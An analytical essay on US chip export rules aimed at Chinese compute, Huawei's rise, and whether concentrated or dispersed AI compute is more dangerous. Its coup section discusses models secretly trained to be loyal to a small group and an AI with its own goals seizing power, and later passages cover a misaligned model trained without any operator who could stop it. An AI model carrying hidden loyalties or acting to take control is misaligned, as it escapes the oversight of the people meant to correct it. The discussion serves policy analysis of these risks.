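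The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Officials will review applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

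"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Colossus 1 has about 400 times that much compute. A Chinese developer that wanted 100,000 H100e without a licence would have to spread them over more than 130 sites. Training one model across those sites could still break the rule, because the threshold also applies to the combined compute of data centres networked to work as a unit.

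Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a US licence to buy chips that Microsoft could install in Malaysia without one, which gives the hyperscalers another advantage over smaller owners.

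Malaysia has a lot at stake, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) writes that Chinese companies dominate chip rental in South-East Asia and expects both them and lenders to the region's data centres to lose out.

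Some of this compute may find other users. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that operators in Asia are trying to rent it to American customers. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7 percent to $7.19 between the end of October and late November, although the wider chip surplus probably contributed.

Earlier in November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. A private company was thus deciding how much compute Chinese developers could rent before the government had issued its rule.

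### How much compute Chinese companies have

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. It was smaller than the share of any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

That figure excludes chips rented abroad, smuggled chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. The Institute for Progress tried to count more of these and put Chinese companies' total at 3.6 million H100e, excluding chips rented abroad. If chip sales kept growing at their 2025 pace, the world's stock was around 40 million H100e by October 2026, and the Chinese total would be about 9 percent of it. Their share may have risen during 2026, or the wider count may have included chips that Epoch AI left out. In either case, American companies have several times as much computing power.

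Smuggling is unlikely to change that conclusion. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, and reports of at least tens of thousands of chips in 2025. Closing the gap would take millions. Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold 256 chips, far too few to explain the company's success.

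### Why the models are so close

The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1 and the lag of leading Chinese models at about 6.5 months. That lag is shorter than the compute gap implies. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should need ln 16/ln 6 ≈ 1.55 years, or about 19 months, to match the leader's current model. In 6.5 months the requirement falls only 2.6-fold, which leaves a factor of about six unexplained.

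Part of that factor may come from comparing countries instead of developers. Several American laboratories split the national total and repeat much of one another's research, so no single American model benefits from all 16 units.

Chinese developers may also get more from each chip. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how scarcity pushed them towards models that need less compute and software that makes better use of it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 with far less training compute, may be an example. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on a 750-billion-parameter model. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times that size.

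The evidence for rented chips is more direct. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, concludes that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips that they access through foreign partners. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The average age of its newest model would then rise from three months to six. If every Chinese developer slowed as much, the average gap between open and closed models could grow from about four months to seven, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

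American companies and officials put more weight on distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, describes allegations that Moonshot improperly used distillation for Kimi K3 and also used controlled Nvidia chips. The Chinese government has rejected American accusations of "aggressive and malicious" distillation. But one of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November. If that is right, distillation was saving Z.ai time or compute. The same source said the remote-access rule could push the release into 2027.

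These explanations overlap, because a developer can use rented chips to train an efficient model on a rival's answers. The evidence is strongest for rental, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. A slowdown in 2027 wouldn't show which mattered most, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips at the same time as distillation is becoming harder.

### Huawei and a second supply chain

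Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in official Nvidia exports after the US government tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang warned that the controls would produce Chinese rivals. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that argument, but China's plans support it. Huawei says its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. Geopolitechs, citing the Financial Times, described three Huawei chip plants under construction in 2025 and expected them to free capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for smaller designers such as Cambricon and Biren. Beijing is reportedly reluctant to let Chinese companies buy even the Nvidia H200s that Washington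 now permits.

Huawei is still a small supplier by world standards. Epoch AI expects the chips it makes in 2026 to provide less than 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. If that ratio doubled every year, Huawei would need more than four and a half years to catch up. Practitioners at the conference put its processors about two generations behind, and one described them as "less than H100".

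High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in China's AI chip production, which suggests that the December 2024 controls hit a weak point. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while the report's baseline forecast for Huawei's AI chips requires at most 20,000. China can make many more processors than it can supply with this memory. If a Chinese company learned to produce enough of it, the United States would have less leverage at one of the production steps with the fewest suppliers.

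The remote-access rule could speed up the shift to Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress expects American designs to provide about 65 percent of Chinese companies' compute in 2027. If those companies lost all 2.8 million H100e of their rented compute, and all of it used American designs, just over half of their remaining compute would use other chips. The controls would then have reduced China's compute in the short run and given Huawei a larger guaranteed market. That would disperse chipmaking across the world, though a Chinese developer with nowhere else to buy might depend on Huawei as heavily as others depend on Nvidia.

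American officials accept that risk because they fear advanced models might aid the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which the bureau's rule cites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as closing a way around existing law. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster, which advises companies, calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. Further controls may follow. Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026) describes lawmakers trying to add several to the annual defence bill.

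Chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes. Once the model is public, American cloud companies can run it too. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A developer with little compute can therefore have wide influence, as long as it can train a competitive successor before its last model goes out of date. It also needs permission to publish. According to Asia Society, leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but press reports in 2026 indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

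## Whether concentrated or dispersed compute is more dangerous

The United States restricts chip exports partly to limit how many parties have the most capable AI. This makes sense if the main danger comes from new parties gaining access, but it could make the danger worse if the main threat is those who already have the most compute.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts the two dangers in separate categories. Misuse covers deliberate harm, including attacks by individuals who could do with AI what once took a team of experts. Systemic risks include power concentrating in a few hands, which can happen without anyone planning it. The paper calls a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of humanity but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as existential even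 if it killed few people. This is a reason to fear concentration more, since a society that survives a terrible attack can still learn from it, although an engineered pandemic might leave no survivors.

### How a small group might take power

A coup fails if enough soldiers refuse to follow orders or enough officials refuse to keep the government running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI able to do these jobs would remove that check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Staff at an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them before governments and armies adopt those models. Or a small group could keep the strongest models for planning, cyberattacks and weapons design to itself.

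Compute can bring about the last of these only if somebody first has far more of it than their rivals. Nobody did at the end of 2025, when even Google owned only a quarter of the world's AI chips. The projection that OpenAI and Anthropic will together have about 80 percent of the world's AI compute within five years depends on growth that may not last.

The extra compute must also produce a lead in capability. So far, open-weight models and Chinese laboratories trail the leaders by only months, though these comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies use only internally. Even without a lead, a laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of its model, which would matter if the copies were doing the work of soldiers and officials.

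A sudden breakthrough could widen the gap between the leading developer and the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the worst case would be a breakthrough that let its discoverer find all the other possible improvements before anyone else. Competition between many developers would offer little protection in that case.

Finally, AI has to be good enough to replace the helpers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Running a country is open-ended too, so plotters would probably still need many people today. But a coup doesn't require publishable research, and AI's abilities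 are changing quickly.

Plotters who used AI in place of human helpers would have few people left to restrain it. If the AI's goals differed from theirs, it could take power for itself, so an attempted coup could also lead to a loss of human control.

The case for fearing concentration would be weaker if rivals kept matching the leader's best internal models, or if large organisations tried and failed to replace most of their staff with AI. Reliable tests for hidden loyalties would remove much of the danger posed by a company's own staff.

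### Owning chips and controlling models

The owner of a data centre can refuse to run a model but doesn't decide how the model behaves. SpaceX can take back Colossus 1, for example, but that would not give it control of Claude, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour during training.

Spreading chips among more owners does little to protect against secret loyalties, because a loyalty that someone trained into a popular model would be present in every copy, including those on privately owned machines. Publishing the parameters would help outsiders look for such a loyalty only if they knew how to recognise one. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits to look for secret loyalties.

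A government can have power over chips and models it doesn't own, and counts of chip owners don't measure that power. The licence requirement that led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models is evidence that a state can restrain a leading developer. It also suggests how a head of state might cut off opponents' access while keeping the models for the government's own use.

### Dangerous capabilities in more hands

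The danger from dispersal grows with the number of people who could do serious harm. Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and all N holders act independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the risk is 0.1 percent a year with ten holders and 63 percent with 10,000. Defences that stopped 99 percent of attempts would lower the second figure to about 1 percent. The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the case for dispersal depends on good defences. The formula treats every holder as equally powerful, so it leaves out the main reason to fear concentration. Ten parties with most of the world's compute could do things that 10,000 laptop owners could not, such as overthrow a government.

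Some harmful capabilities have already spread, such as GLM-5.3's ability to turn Firefox security fixes into attacks. Such attacks could do a lot of damage, but far less than a catastrophe on Grey and Segerie's scale. Causing a catastrophe might also require equipment, materials and practical skill that a model can't supply.

Concentrated ownership of chips has not stopped this kind of spread. Companies with large computing budgets trained most of the best open-weight models and then published them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that a published model still doesn't give everyone the same power, because most people can't afford the specialised hardware needed to run it on a large scale. Concentrated compute may therefore limit how many attacks a small group can attempt, even when it doesn't limit access to the model.

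A few quiet years would be only weak evidence that dispersal is safe, since a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has a 90 percent chance of not happening in ten years. Smaller incidents and near misses are more informative. If dangerous capabilities became widely available and serious incidents did not increase, the case against dispersal would be much weaker.

### Compute as a lever for governments

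Governments can try to limit either danger through hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. It gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern. Compute is detectable because large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell or rent it, and quantifiable because officials can count chips and operations. Its supply is also concentrated, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms, such as ASML and TSMC.

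These properties would let a government require cloud companies to report large training runs, subsidise compute for useful research, or insist that several parties approve a risky run before it starts. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be wise.

Such rules could exempt most computers. In 2022, only about one in 400,000 chips produced was an AI chip for data centres. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Buying that much compute from a cloud company in early 2024 would have cost at least $100 million, far beyond any university laboratory's budget.

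However, a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer two years later needs only 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁶. Marin planned a run of nearly that size on donated hardware. Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models at any given time to keep needing more compute, so governments could still supervise those, but they could not keep older capabilities scarce in this way.

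Watching only the largest data centres would also not be enough if small, specialised models became dangerous. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. The 2023 order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences than for other models.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that governing compute could itself concentrate power. Centralised authority has often led to suppressed dissent and bad economic decisions, and companies may try to influence the regulator for their benefit. A remote off-switch built into chips, like the backdoor in Bitmain's mining machines, would also be a target for attackers.

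To limit abuse, Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and use compute controls only for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They also recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year, protecting whistle-blowers and putting independent inspectors inside the regulator. These safeguards depend on courts and legislatures that can overrule the regulator, so they are weakest in the countries where abuse is most likely.

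American export controls show that governments can already restrict hardware more effectively than models. If small training runs started to produce models as good as those from the largest runs, restricting compute would no longer be a useful way to control AI.

### What decentralised training would change

Supervising data centres works only if developers train their models there. Kryś and colleagues consider what would happen if communities pooled their own machines instead. More groups could develop capable models, and governments would find large training runs harder to detect. If the network had no coordinator, there would also be no operator for a regulator to order to stop. This would be especially serious if a model were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers didn't intend.

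No such network existed when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025, and the larger runs since then have had somebody in charge. A government could have stopped Pluralis's run, for example, by ordering one company to end it.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, consider fears about decentralized training overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025). Only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even across several sites, so officials have few companies to watch. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines, so its wider use could change this.

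*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if the methods keep improving. It also cites a more radical sceptic, Mueller, who argues that governing AI compute would require total control over distributed computing and calls this unrealistic at best. Mueller's objection is stronger against attempts to govern all AI than against rules for the few companies that can train frontier models today.

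Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to keep their lead, since they can adopt any training method that works. Decentralised training is therefore likely to weaken supervision of less advanced models first. It could also let communities own models together and let people contribute private data without handing it to a large company. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether the trend is good overall, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if these models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve. If a network without a coordinator trained a model close to the frontier, that would be strong evidence that this view is too relaxed.

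### Many owners under common rules

Chips can have many owners and still share one shutdown mechanism. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, suggests that industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign an approval each week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could halt a rival's machines while running their own. The aim would be to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years in an emergency. Buterin would turn to this only if legal liability proved too weak.

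If algorithms improve sixfold a year, developers left with a tenth of their compute would need about 15 months before they could train a model as good as the current best. The delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need compute to improve algorithms. A 90 percent cut in compute could therefore delay developers for roughly as long as Buterin wants.

But the brake would take years to become effective, because chips already in use don't have the component. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and none of these chips were retired, they would still make up a tenth of the stock two and a half years after the rule began.

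Requiring all three signatures also creates a risk of accidental shutdown. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be about 14 percent a year. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that chance to about 0.02 percent, but then two bodies could keep the chips running over the third's objections. They would have the kind of power that Bittensor's keyholders already hold over their network.

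Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence and notes that safety laws usually exempt them. If major powers refused to put their own military chips under a common rule, the rule would restrain everyone except the militaries he fears most.

### Public compute and outside checks

Public compute would give universities and other independent groups hardware that no AI company controls. Marciniak wants researchers to be able to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. Such testing takes far less hardware than competing at the frontier, since a single server can hold a trillion-parameter open-weight model. But researchers can't examine a closed model's parameters without the developer's permission, no matter how many chips they have.

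Sastry and colleagues also discuss a much larger joint international project to build advanced AI, often compared with the physics laboratory CERN. It would put frontier compute under shared control but also gather it in one place. Whether that reduced the risk of a coup would depend on how many governments could block a decision to misuse the compute.

Public compute can also end up with those who already have the most. Leading research universities received most of the computing time on the shared American system. New public hardware would do little to check concentrated power if it went mainly to the same institutions, or if the researchers who used it rarely found problems that companies had missed.

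Other proposals accept that a few companies will own most of the compute and try to hold them accountable. Marciniak doesn't regard size itself as a violation of anyone's rights. The danger is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. Regulators can address any of these conditions without breaking up the company, for example by making it easier to switch providers or creating a right to independent review. Such checks would fail if a company could ignore an adverse finding or choose reviewers who never made one.

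A plan that relies on a trusted leader would lack such checks when they matter most. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes one called Plan C, in which laboratories that care about safety would get ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin objects that a closed race would centralise decisions and breed mistrust, even among these laboratories. In a reply to the writer Scott Alexander, he proposed wider access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). No company with a clear lead has ever stopped to let others inspect its work, which weakens the case for Plan C. However, the wider access Buterin proposes would also give attackers better models.

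### Resilience and defensive technology

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case for adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread by preventing harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage. It argues that as more developers build advanced AI, controlling who has it becomes harder and blocks more beneficial uses.

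A resilient response to the attacks on Firefox would be to get security updates to users sooner. If everyone had the update before an attacker could study it, the attack would be worthless.

Buterin also prefers defences that don't give more power to a central authority. His "d/acc" stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. He fears that if attack remains easier than defence, dispersal will end either in catastrophe or in power concentrated in someone who offers protection and never gives up that power. But he distrusts strong central authorities too, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air.

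Buterin imagines a virus in 2042 that air filters have already slowed. About 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out. If these precautions completely kept those people from catching or spreading the virus, they would be enough to end the outbreak as long as each case would infect fewer than 2.5 others on average with filters alone. Measles typically infects twelve or more in a population without immunity, so for a disease that contagious the filters would have to prevent most of the transmission.

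Buterin thinks the strongest objection to his approach is that it may be too slow. Better buildings, vaccines and software may take decades, and when he wrote, some AI safety researchers expected superintelligence within about six years. People would also have to keep choosing defensive projects when others paid better. Defenses such as air filters also can't stop a coup, although the institutional reforms that Kapoor and colleagues propose might make one harder.

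*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out how to assess a country's vulnerability to advanced AI and its ability to cope. Researchers could use such assessments to test whether resilience reduces harm, by comparing countries where people have access to the same models. If the well-prepared countries suffered as much harm as the others, or if attackers kept improving faster than defenders, governments would have much more reason to restrict access.
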